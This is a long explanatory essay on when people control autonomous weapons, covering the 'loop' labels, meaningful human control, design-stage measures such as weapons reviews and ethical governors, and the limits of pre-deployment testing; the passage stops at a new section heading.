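# Human control of autonomous weapons at the design stage and at deployment

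## Autonomous weapons and the three points at which a person can decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People build and deploy the weapon, but its sensors and software then determine which object it strikes, and when. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over the talks. Much of the disagreement, there and among scholars, is about at what stage people must exercise control over these weapons. Some hold that people exercise it when they specify, build and test the weapon, while others hold that law and morality also require a human decision when an armed force uses it.

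The principle was already in use during the Second World War, when Germany used an acoustic torpedo that ran for 400 metres, switched on a set of microphones and then steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), by the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs, begins with this torpedo and also explains which functions count. Of the many things a weapon may do by itself, only selecting a target and attacking it are what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and others call "critical functions". An aircraft that refuels itself in mid-air but relies on a pilot on the ground to pick the target and fire is therefore not an autonomous weapon system.

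### From sensor to attack

The British organisation Article 36, which works on legal controls over weapons, described the mechanism in a 2019 policy note. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, and software compares the data with target profiles that people encoded beforehand. When something matches a profile, actuators apply force to it without a person first evaluating the sensor data.

A target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. For a weapon that attacks radar stations, it is a kind of radio signal. For one with a heat-sensitive camera, it might be a warm object of a certain size and outline. The profile is always a proxy for the intended target, so it may not distinguish an enemy tank from a farmer's bulldozer with a similar heat and outline.

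People usually also limit the area the weapon may search and how long it may search. Together with the profile, these limits determine what the weapon can do once it is on its way. The word "select" can mislead because it suggests a choice. In the view of the Advisory Council on International Affairs, the weapon responds to signals from its sensors by following rules that people wrote, and makes no decisions itself.

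A loitering munition is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive on. Suppose its makers have given it a camera and software that recognises armoured vehicles, and a commander sends it to search a 10 km by 10 km square for two hours. It flies back and forth over the square while the software scores each object in view. When an object's score passes a threshold, the munition dives on it and explodes. If no object passes within two hours, the munition ditches.

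If the square lies in empty desert, the only vehicles within a day's drive may belong to an enemy tank column. If it lies around a town instead, the same munition, running the same software for the same two hours, may encounter buses, tractors and ambulances. A family may be sheltering beside a parked tank, or a tank crew may have climbed out with their hands up. A car at 50 km an hour can cross the square in 12 minutes, and a person can walk across it within the two hours, so the commander's information about who is inside may be wrong long before the munition finds anything.

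The difference matters because of international humanitarian law, the law on how parties may fight an armed conflict. Three of its rules come up constantly:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may direct force only at lawful targets, meaning fighters and military objects. Civilians are off limits unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and so is anyone who has surrendered or whom wounds have put out of action.
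- **Proportionality.** Attackers must hold back when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do what is feasible to verify their targets and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, which includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Before take-off, a commander can answer all of these questions with some confidence for the desert, but around the town the answers change from street to street and minute to minute.

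### Design, activation and engagement

People can make decisions about the munition at three points. The earliest is design, which here covers everything decided before anyone assigns the weapon to an operation: the specification, the training data, the software, the testing, and the legal check of a new weapon (a weapons review). The makers decide that the munition will hunt armoured vehicles rather than lorries, for example. They choose the images from which the software learns what an armoured vehicle looks like, and they set the threshold. With a lower threshold, the munition hits more tanks but also more tractors. The makers make these choices for all future uses at once, without knowing the particular desert or town where the munition will be used.

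Activation comes next, when a commander or operator sets the weapon searching in a given place for a given time. The commander did not write the target profile and probably cannot change it, but chooses the area, the duration and the moment of launch, and can decide not to launch. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) has treated control at this point separately from control during development, and describes activation as a decision to use a particular weapon for a particular purpose.

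Engagement is the application of force to one particular target, in this case the dive onto one vehicle. A person can decide at this point only if the munition sends back a picture and waits for approval, or at least leaves time for a veto. Decisions at engagement are sometimes made with little information. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computers. Such a pilot still has a particular target to think about, which the munition's commander does not.

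Activation and engagement both belong to the deployment stage, which runs from the decision to use a weapon in an operation until that use ends. This causes much confusion. Someone who demands "a human decision when the weapon is used" may want a person to approve each vehicle, or may accept a person approving only the square and the two hours. The difference between these demands grows with the number of munitions. If the commander launches ten with one order, that activation can lead to ten engagements in ten different places.

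International humanitarian law defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Most commentators, as Article 36 noted, accept that one attack can include several applications of force against several targets. An attack can therefore be larger than an engagement, but nobody has set a limit on how much larger.

The usual routine for targets that appear during an operation shows how the timing of human approval shifts. *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow, 2019) describes the American version, which has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Legal approval comes in the fourth step, after people have located, classified and followed a particular object. With the loitering munition, finding, fixing, tracking and engaging all happen on board after launch, so any human approval has to come before the first step, when there is no object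 yet to approve. The Advisory Council on International Affairs made the same point about autonomous weapons in general, writing that the definitive decision to use force moves from just before the strike to the earlier moment of deployment and activation.

Whether that move is acceptable depends on which judgements can also be made earlier. Dahlmann and Dickow think that some legal considerations can be settled in the run-up to an attack and that others must wait for the actual situation. A commander in the desert can establish in the morning that the tank column is a lawful target and rely on that at noon, but can't establish in the morning that no ambulance will be beside a particular tank at noon.

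### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers on the subject instead classify weapons by where the person stands in relation to "the loop", the process of selecting and attacking a target. The Advisory Council on International Affairs gave examples for the three usual labels.

With a human in the loop, a person chooses or approves each target. Guided missiles are an example, because a person picks the target and the missile steers itself there. Operators can redirect some of them, such as the latest Tomahawk cruise missile, to a new target in flight, but they can't redirect "fire-and-forget" missiles.

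With a human on the loop, the weapon picks individual targets of a known type while a person watches and can stop it. The Dutch examples are Goalkeeper, a gun system that defends frigates against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence missile. Both work at great speed in fairly simple surroundings. Operators may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, but they can shut the system down afterwards.

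When a human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. The standard case is Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks enemy radar installations that meet its criteria. Its operators know the type of target, the area and the duration of the search, but not which radar it will hit or whether it will hit any. The loitering munition in the example would work the same way against tanks if it had no radio link.

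The Dutch advisers used the term "autonomous weapon" only for this last group, in which nobody can stop an attack after launch. The definition given at the outset depends on who selects the target, so it also covers Goalkeeper and Patriot when they pick targets themselves, even if a person can still stop the attack. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether autonomous weapons already exist results from this difference in definitions.

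The labels are useful, but they do not show when a person made a decision. A fire-and-forget missile counts as having a human in the loop because a person chose its target. After launch, however, neither that person nor the operator of a Harpy can do anything if a bus pulls up beside the target. The difference is that the missile's operator chose a specific object, while the Harpy's operator chose a type of object. The label reflects that difference but not the time between choice and impact. A person in the loop also may not be thinking about the decision. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is known as automation bias, and an operator who approves every suggestion within a second still counts as being in the loop.

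"On the loop" is looser still, because it describes only an opportunity to intervene. The frigate's crew may have decided nothing about the particular missile that Goalkeeper fired at, and their last real decision could have been to switch the system on that morning. A weapon's supervisor can lack awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and any means of doing so, such as a communication link. The operator needs all three for supervision to amount to control, according to the ICRC (2019).

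Finally, "out of the loop" covers both the desert and the town. It would also cover both a five-minute search of one field and a week-long search of a province, although the commander's knowledge at activation is much more useful in the first case. The size of the loop is also open to dispute. The Dutch advisers also described a "wider loop" that covers the planning of the whole operation and includes a Harpy operator who is outside the narrow loop.

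Several people close to the debate have given up on these terms. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert group critical of autonomous weapons, called them "gross" in a statement in Geneva in 2019. Heather Roff, a researcher who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, holds a rather different position but makes a similar criticism in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written just after a 2024 conference in Vienna. She finds "the loop" unhelpful because it makes people think of a hand on a trigger. She points out that no one physically controls a sling stone after release either, and argues that control over weapons has always consisted of rules and processes.

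### Control by design and control in use

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) drew a more useful distinction, between "control by design" and "control in use". The German Foreign Office funded the panel, a group of engineers, lawyers, political scientists and former soldiers, to advise the Geneva talks. ICRAC welcomed the distinction and added that ultimate responsibility for force lies in the specific context of its use.

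The panel has explained control by design in two different ways. Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018) reports that Marcel Dickow, at a Geneva event in April 2018, described it as technical requirements, built into the machine, that enable human control, and gave the interface as his example. iPRAW's *LAWS and Export Control Regimes* (2020) describes it as restricting what a weapon can do through deliberate design choices, above all in how it selects and attacks targets. Both describe control in use in much the same way, as the procedures through which people exercise control during an attack.

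An abort button on the loitering munition's console fits the 2018 description, and a software lock that prevents the munition from diving on anything outside the square fits the 2020 one. The lock works whether or not anyone is watching, but the button works only if somebody is at the console, understands what the munition is about to do and has time to press it. So part of what is called control by design only prepares for control in use, and any claim that design alone can suffice has to rest on the locks. The panel asked for both kinds of control and did not claim that design alone could suffice. It held that both kinds require a person who understands the situation and has options to intervene during the operation. It added that the seller of such a weapon cannot guarantee how much control the buyer's forces will exercise.

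In 2019 iPRAW gave states in Geneva an example of how the right mixture of controls varies. It compared a system that shoots down incoming shells with one that also fires back at the place the shells came from. Both select and engage targets without human intervention. The panel thought that design plus continued supervision after activation could provide meaningful control of the interceptor. But before the second system fires back, a person has to understand what is at the source of the enemy fire, which might be a gun in a field or in a schoolyard, and make a legal judgement. As with the munition used over the desert and around the town, the function is the same but the surroundings differ.

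The panel called the arrangement in the running example "boxed autonomy". People gather the information and set all the safeguards in advance, and the weapon then operates within limits of space and time while nobody has an up-to-date picture of the situation. Anja Dahlmann presented this in 2018 as the scenario with the least human control. A smaller square contains fewer tractors, and a shorter search leaves less time for the family to arrive, but software that mistakes one tractor in fifty for a tank will still do so within those limits. iPRAW told states in 2019 that the limits only soften the effects of autonomous functioning and do not make the system itself more predictable.

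### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase that has dominated the debate came out of an argument about British policy. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". His ministry had been less categorical in a 2011 doctrine note. It described going from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said such firing would be entirely legal provided the controlling system appropriately assessed the requirements of the law. The ministry thought autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets are easy to tell apart and there is little clutter, but expected this to be of little help in cities.

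Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that requiring "human control" alone would exclude no weapons, because nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters of the mission. The organisation therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over *individual attacks*, with at least these elements: adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why any specific object has been suggested as a target; a positive action by a human operator to initiate the attack; and accountability for the people who assess the information and carry out the attack.

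This is in spirit a demand for a decision at deployment, but it doesn't settle when the decision must be made. Launching the munition is a positive action that initiates an attack, so a decision at activation might be enough. But nobody can know why a specific object has been suggested as a target until the camera has found one, which suggests that the decision must come at engagement. Article 36 accepted that a single attack may include several target objects, but objected to a weapon that carries out multiple attacks, since each attack needs its own timely consideration. It set no limit on how long one attack may last or how large an area it may cover, so two hours over 100 square kilometres could count as one attack or several.

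*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts from two premises: that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them, without real awareness, is not in control either. The paper explicitly leaves some questions open for negotiation, including how far away in time a person may be from the act and how much human control can be programmed into the technology. It requires a person to start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and it rules out letting the weapon move from one attack to the next without a human order. But "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the paper spreads control over the periods before, during and after use.

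Some of this vagueness was deliberate. By Roff's later account, Moyes said privately that the phrase was a political concept, meant to bring states to the negotiating table. It helped to do that, but Horowitz and Scharre had warned in 2015 that without a clear definition it risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They also noticed that people used it for different purposes. Some took it as a guide to designing and using weapons so that they can comply with existing law. Others wanted a separate legal requirement, which a weapon could fail even if its use broke no existing rule, partly because they feared a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and no person can fairly be held responsible. In their own version, Horowitz and Scharre call for informed, conscious decisions by operators and for proper design, testing and training, but they do not say whether more of one can make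 up for less of another. States in Geneva still invoke the phrase, and a draft text before them includes the similar wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

Both sides can therefore endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about the loitering munition. Its makers set the target profile and the threshold long before the commander had heard of the town, and once launched it will dive on anything that meets them. If designers have already decided what the weapon will attack, what does the person using it still decide?

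## Control at the design stage and the case that it is enough

The commander who launches the loitering munition chooses an area, a duration and a launch time. Designers have already settled most of the rest, some of it before anyone wrote code. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) points out that organisations set a system's goals long before engineers start programming, although discussions of military AI often treat legal and ethical questions as a matter for the end user. An army that orders a munition for use in all terrain has made a decision about its use in towns, even if nobody considered towns at the time.

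### What designers settle

The sensors that designers choose limit what any target profile can pick out. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that combines radar with acoustic and seismic readings, which can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a heavy bulldozer. A commander can work around this by keeping the weapon away from farms and building sites, or by using it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still deployed.

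Gaps in training data are harder for a commander to see than the lack of a seismic sensor, which the manual can list. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that software trained on unrepresentative examples may systematically misidentify targets. If the makers trained the munition mostly on pictures of tanks in open desert, for example, it may do badly among walls and parked lorries, and the commander will not find that gap in the manual if the makers overlooked it.

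Designers must also decide how much doubt about a target should stop the weapon from firing. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, describes how this might be done for human targets as well as vehicles. Attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and Schmitt and Thurnher take this to mean enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Programmers could give values to sensor readings, so that a small body, possibly a child's, would lower the estimated likelihood that the person is a fighter, and firing a weapon would raise it. They would then set the level of doubt at which the weapon holds fire. Since more doubt is tolerable in the middle of a battle than in a quiet district, a weapon with one fixed level suits only some places.

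The same goes for civilian harm. Armed forces already estimate how many civilians a strike may kill, based on the blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a weapon to make this estimate, but weighing the result against military advantage is much harder. They suggest that a person set a maximum for each kind of target beforehand. They think one civilian death for one enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. A munition that estimated two deaths would then not attack. Destroying a tank far from the front brings less advantage than destroying one that is firing on friendly troops, so designers must either set the maximum very low or let a commander change it before launch.

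Limits on area and time can come from hardware or software. A weapon with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away, as Wood notes, and a weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building. Software can confine a weapon to certain coordinates or deactivate it an hour after launch. Schmitt and Thurnher would allow a weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers to operate where there are no civilians, but only if people can confine it to that place. Arguably they must also be able to limit how long it operates, since few places stay empty for long. With the loitering munition, the designers build the area lock and the timer, and the commander enters the square and the two hours. Without the timer, the commander can't stop the munition before its fuel runs out.

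Other rules govern when the weapon holds fire. When it reaches its limits, it can break off the attack or pause and request an operator's decision. An unmanned weapon could also wait until somebody shoots at it, which would remove much of the doubt about who is a fighter. Designers must also decide what happens if an enemy jams the radio link of a drone whose operator normally picks each target. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which Schmitt and Thurnher discuss, required that such a drone not start selecting new targets itself. Without that rule, jamming could turn a weapon with a human in the loop into an autonomous one.

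If an operator has any part in the attack, the interface determines what that person sees and can do. The directive called for interfaces that trained operators readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A munition that sends back only a small grey picture gives its operator less information than one that also shows the score and what produced it.

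A weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier can still be acceptable if its surroundings make that judgement unnecessary. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, compares anti-personnel landmines with Phalanx, an American gun system that defends ships much as Goalkeeper does. Neither can make the distinction. Many states have banned the mines, but Phalanx causes no similar alarm, because almost nothing except an incoming missile flies fast and low towards a warship at sea. The designers could foresee those conditions, which makes Phalanx about the best example for relying on design. The makers of the loitering munition cannot count on such predictable surroundings.

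### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made an early proposal for building legal limits into software, which he set out most fully in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. His "ethical governor" is a component that sits between the software that plans a robot's actions and the robot's weapons. Whenever a planned action involves lethal force, the governor checks it against constraints that people wrote beforehand, based on the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement.

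Some constraints are prohibitions, such as a ban on firing near a protected building, and others are obligations, such as an order to attack a certain class of target in a certain zone. The governor lets the action through only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it, so the robot holds fire by default. The governor then searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that would achieve the required effect with acceptable civilian harm. If there is none, it blocks the shot.

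The governor relies on recognition software, so if that software labels a tractor as a tank, the governor applies good rules to the wrong object. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller report a related objection from another roboticist, Noel Sharkey. He argues that sensors may show that something is a human but little more, that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to turn into code, and that the necessary common sense may be beyond computation. Arkin's scheme also kept a human involved through a "responsibility advisor", which an operator would use to authorise the mission and accept responsibility for it before the robot set off.

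### What a weapons review examines

The main legal check on design is the weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty doesn't set a procedure. Corn writes that very few states have a robust programme, perhaps because those that bought weapons abroad assumed the producing state had checked them. The United States is not a party to the protocol but started its own reviews two years before the treaty. An authorised Defense Department lawyer carries them out. For autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher describe a policy of two reviews, one before formal development and one before the weapon enters service. They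 also think any significant modification calls for another. If that is right, new recognition software for the loitering munition could well require a fresh review, even if the aircraft and warhead stayed the same.

The reviewer's questions are fairly narrow. Under the US Air Force instruction that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, the reviewer first asks whether any specific rule bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, the reviewer considers whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury and whether people can direct it at a specific military objective. The reviewer judges the weapon by its intended use, not by every possible misuse. Their example is the inaccurate SCUD missiles that Iraq launched in 1990–91. Firing them at cities was plainly unlawful, but the missiles were not unlawful in themselves, because Iraq could have used them against troops in open desert. By the same reasoning,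 the loitering munition could pass a review for use in the desert even if its software performed very badly in towns.

Reviewers generally leave out proportionality and precautions, because both depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. Schmitt and Thurnher mention one exception, malware built for a single known attack, where the designers can foresee the target and the damage. For other weapons, a favourable review doesn't mean that a lawyer has approved any particular use. This weakens the case for relying on design alone, since the most formal legal check at that stage leaves out two of the three main targeting rules.

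Article 36 obliges the state to reach a conclusion on a weapon's legality and to act on it by abandoning the weapon, changing it or restricting its use, but it gives the reviewers no power to issue orders. An early review can save money by steering engineers away from features that would fail later. In the United States, the 2012 directive required a completed legal review, realistic testing and adequate training before autonomous weapons outside its standard categories could be fielded, but it left the approval to senior officials. Corn wants a firmer rule that would bar a weapon from service if it can't meet the legal requirements or if nobody can effectively validate the claim that it does.

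### The argument for relying on design

Corn gives the most direct argument for moving legal assurance into development and procurement. With an ordinary rifle, compliance depends far more on the soldier who decides when and where to shoot than on the earlier legal review. Corn thinks truly autonomous weapons reverse this, because commanders will use them according to criteria set by others and will otherwise have very little influence on how the weapons operate. If he is right, compliance depends mainly on what happens before the weapon reaches the commander.

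Corn supports this by comparing the weapon with a soldier. Nobody controls a soldier's judgement at the instant of firing either, but armies may lawfully send soldiers into battle because training and discipline give reasonable confidence in how they will behave. He likens the autonomous weapon to a replacement who goes into combat straight from basic training, whose commander has to rely on that training because there is no time to train with the new unit. Corn wants greater confidence in the weapon than in a soldier because nobody can complete its preparation in the field.

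Corn thinks engineers can supply that confidence. A soldier's flaws may stay hidden until he commits an atrocity, whereas specialists can examine and debug software. This is more plausible for hand-written rules than for image recognition learned from examples, where engineers may see that the software keeps mistaking tractors for tanks but find no line of code to correct.

Corn would have the armed forces define the weapon's task, purpose and permitted uses at the outset. The state would set national standards of compliance, and lawyers who understand the technology would review the weapon against its intended task. He would also extend criminal responsibility to officials who approve a weapon after inadequate checks. These measures would make for a better weapon, but defenders of autonomous weapons need several further claims to explain why careful preparation could replace a person's decision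 during an attack.

Critics object that machines can't make the value judgements that the law requires, such as how much civilian harm is excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher largely agree, at least for the foreseeable future, but reply that people make those judgements earlier. Someone who sets the limit at one civilian per tank has weighed lives against military advantage and turned the result into a number. The munition then only compares its estimate of civilian harm with that number. Schmitt and Thurnher liken such thresholds to the rules of engagement that armies give to soldiers, which may be much stricter than the law. Opponents answer that commanders may not fix their discretion in advance, but a person does seem to have made a judgement, however crude.

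The case also depends on the machine only carrying out what people decided. Wood, like the Dutch advisers, holds that autonomous weapons make no decisions of their own. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. If people control the policy, they still make the decision even when no one is involved at the moment of firing.

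This fits some parts of the munition better than others. People wrote the rule that keeps it inside the square and chose its threshold for firing. But it learned to recognise armoured vehicles through training, and possibly nobody can say how it recognises them. Weapons that go on learning during use fit even less well. Wood excludes them from his argument, and the German research institute GIGA notes that programmers can't predict how learning algorithms will evolve in deployment.

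Defenders also say that the law regulates results. Lena Trabucco argues in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* that international humanitarian law does not explicitly require human control. It requires any weapon or tactic to comply with existing obligations, so an autonomous weapon that complies breaks no separate rule by lacking an operator. Cherry (2021) goes further and argues that American procedures for procurement, review and use already ensure compliance.

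McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention*, separates the direct operation of a weapon, such as assessing a target, aiming and pulling a trigger, from the broader measures by which states keep force lawful. These include weapons reviews, training, rules of engagement and the vetting of targets. A state could give up direct operation and keep the rest. However, much of the rest belongs to deployment, because people vet targets and write rules of engagement for a particular conflict, often for a particular operation, without the weapon's makers present. The argument from results also works only if the targeting rules don't require a person's judgement during the attack.

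### Human error and speed

The best-supported claim in the case for design-stage control is that people are bad at identifying targets in combat. Trabucco and Heller cite the 1991 Gulf War, when friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost. They also cite research that attributes 80 to 85 per cent of such accidents to human cognitive errors. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure all impair soldiers' performance, and stress from the threat of harm impairs it most. Soldiers who expect to meet an enemy are also more likely to assume an unknown vehicle is hostile.

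Trabucco and Heller discuss two examples. In one, an attacker sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. In the other, a group of women is cutting grass with metal sickles near the site of earlier attacks. To spare the women, a soldier must recognise that they are wearing ordinary clothes, cutting grass rather than digging a position, and holding sickles rather than rifles. The soldier's own rifle makes this harder. In an experiment Trabucco and Heller describe, people who had the opportunity to use a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, and to raise their own.

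Arkin argues, in Trabucco and Heller's summary, that a machine has no fear and no need to protect itself, and that it could have better sensors, combine information from more sources and avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people disregard whatever doesn't match their expectations. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

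All this is strong evidence about people but much weaker evidence about machines. A computer's correct altitude report doesn't show that software would have held its fire. Trabucco and Heller admit that nobody has systematically compared soldiers with autonomous weapons. They propose doing so task by task, and conclude only that machines might do better in some situations, at least eventually. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* points to reports from the war in Gaza, which suggest that AI systems that help people choose targets can make unlawful harm worse in some circumstances, because armed forces use them to speed up targeting and may rely on unverified output. Those systems are not autonomous weapons, but the reports show that more data processing doesn't by itself lead to fewer mistakes.

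Finally, some attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot. Phalanx has to react to a missile that may be seconds away, and a crew that had to approve every shot might not survive. Schmitt and Thurnher expect this problem to become more common as the pace of fighting rises. An enemy can also jam the link to a remote operator, and a weapon that needs the operator's approval then cannot fire. The argument from speed is strong for a ship under missile attack but weaker for a loitering munition, which may circle for an hour before it finds a target. If it finds a parked tank, waiting an extra minute for a person to check the image may do little harm, unless the enemy has cut the link.

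### The commander in these arguments

These claims support allowing attacks without an operator approving each target. They don't show that control at the design stage is enough on its own, and few of the people who make them think they do. Schmitt and Thurnher call the commander's order to deploy the weapon the "decisive juncture". The commander must understand the weapon's physical limits and the value judgements embedded in it, and must judge whether it will perform lawfully in that place. If the thresholds don't suit the situation and nobody can adjust them, the commander should not use the weapon.

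They also hold that the order becomes harder to defend with time, because the risk of results the commander didn't anticipate grows the longer it has been since a person last set the weapon's parameters. The munition's settings might reflect last month's study of when people use the roads, and those habits may have changed since. Where another available weapon would do the job with less civilian harm and no serious extra risk to its operators, the commander must use that one. The designers can't make that comparison, because they don't know which other weapons will be available at the time.

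Corn comes closest to relying on design alone, though he still has a commander who sends the weapon out under set criteria. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the commander to understand the embedded values and ideally to be able to "dial those values up or down", whereas Corn expects a commander who must essentially take the weapon's capacity for lawful judgement on faith. If Corn is right about what commanders will know, the order to launch is a weak safeguard and nearly everything depends on development. If Schmitt and Thurnher are right, armies will have to teach commanders a good deal about thresholds and doubt values that programmers chose years earlier.

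Control at the design stage would be enough by itself only if a weapon behaved lawfully wherever anyone launched it, or could not be launched where it would behave unlawfully. Phalanx comes close because ships operate at sea. A loitering munition permanently restricted to certain stretches of desert might also qualify, but it would stop qualifying if a refugee camp appeared there.

### Tracking and tracing

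So far, control has meant influence over what the weapon does. Philosophers have tried to say more exactly when influence counts as control. One approach is to consider the whole organisation. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces plan attacks, described a pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Planners have already supplied the coordinates, chosen the weapon and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the target, the onboard computer suggests when to release it, and the pilot never sees the compound. If there is meaningful control here, the armed force exercises it as an organisation, through people who did most of their work before take-off.

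Control can exist at two levels. At the operational level, the armed force plans and limits the mission. At the design level, engineers build a weapon that responds to the right considerations. An autonomous weapon may fly unsupervised and still be subject to both kinds of control. This makes "full" autonomy less alarming than it sounds, though it requires people to do careful work at both levels.

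For the design level, the best-known account comes from two philosophers of technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. They start from the idea of "guidance control", on which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. From this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control, which Wood quotes from their 2018 paper:

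- **Tracking.** The system must be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". These reasons can include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank.
- **Tracing.** People must be able to trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

The tracking condition does not require an operator. It requires the weapon's behaviour to match people's reasons, however many devices and layers of software lie in between. If the commander has a reason not to hit anything outside the square, the munition's lock makes it behave accordingly, with or without an operator. Tracking can also fail when an operator is present, for instance if the display is so confusing that the operator's reasons make no difference to what happens.

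Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless concluded that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition. They thought such weapons can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust flexibly enough to everything that matters morally in their surroundings. The lock tracks one reason very well. But if a tank crew climbs out with their hands up, their surrender is a new and decisive reason not to attack, and the munition will respond to it only if its designers foresaw surrender and enabled the sensors to detect it.

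Wood replies that this asks too much, because the law doesn't require weapons to track reasons at all. He compares the weapons to a thermostat that keeps his office at 72 degrees Fahrenheit. It can't detect that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warmer room. In a more complex version, the thermostat detects that Wood is wearing a thick sweater and cools the room further. He thinks the thermostat is under his control even if he can adjust it only in the morning, and that if the colleague falls ill, he has simply forgotten his duty.

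That seems a fair account of who is to blame. But the company that made the thermostat could never have known about the colleague, whereas Wood could have known that morning. His own proposal for weapons reflects this difference by relying on the people who deploy them to set the place, time and targeting parameters for each mission. The example therefore supports control without an operator much better than control without an informed decision at activation.

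### What designers cannot know about later users

Recent studies of the weapon's whole life cycle show more fully what the people at each stage know. Trabucco's three-part series in *International Law Studies* covers design, operational deployment and tactical engagement in turn. In her summary of the series for Just Security, she says that designers have a large share of control and thinks that a commander's limits on a mission can matter more than last-minute interventions. She adds that operators may have the least control of anyone. These points strengthen the case for control at the design stage, but she also describes a chain of judgements by different people, in which designers have to make theirs without knowing what the others will be.

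Interface designers, for example, can decide whether the screen shows a map, an image or text, but people process information differently, and the same display may lead two operators to different decisions. In the Modern War Institute article, Trabucco compares a system that reports a 95 per cent probability that a target is an enemy with one that stresses the 5 per cent probability that it is not. The numbers are equivalent, yet an operator might approve the strike in one case and refuse in the other. Designers can test both versions on volunteers and pick the one with fewer errors on average, but they still won't know how a particular operator will read it after six uneventful hours or while watching several other munitions.

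Designers also know little about the commander, who may not understand how the weapon fails or may have trained the unit badly. They can't be sure that the weapon will go only where they intended. Opponents will change tactics, and no testing regime can predict every outcome against them. GIGA observes that manufacturers may be cut off from the places where armies use their products. Designers could learn some of this through trials with real units and reports from the field, but the knowledge would arrive too late for the first people to use the weapon.

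Trabucco opens that article with an imaginary drone strike in which these gaps combine. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place, predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authorisation to strike. An operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. With one second left, the drone attacks without having received an answer and kills six noncombatants. She thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether that operator had control. A planner had sent the drone there and authorised it to strike in remote areas. Somebody else, presumably years before, had written software that let the drone attack if no one answered, without knowing who the operator would be or how long that person would need to decide.

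## What testing before deployment can and cannot show

Designers can't foresee every operator or battlefield, but they can test a weapon before an army uses it. Suppose testers run the loitering munition's software on thousands of pictures of tanks, tractors and lorries and count its mistakes. They can then calculate the detection rate, which is the share of real targets that the software recognises, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of everything else that it mistakes for a target. Even if both rates are good enough, the person launching the munition may still have things to check.

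But both numbers depend on the pictures. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems in use, illustrates this with automated driving. Engineers define the roads, weather and traffic in which a car may drive itself, and test results from those conditions support conclusions only about those conditions. Conclusions about other conditions need more evidence. On this view, the claim that "the software mistakes one tractor in fifty for a tank" is incomplete unless it specifies where, in what weather and against which enemy.

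### One weapon in two places

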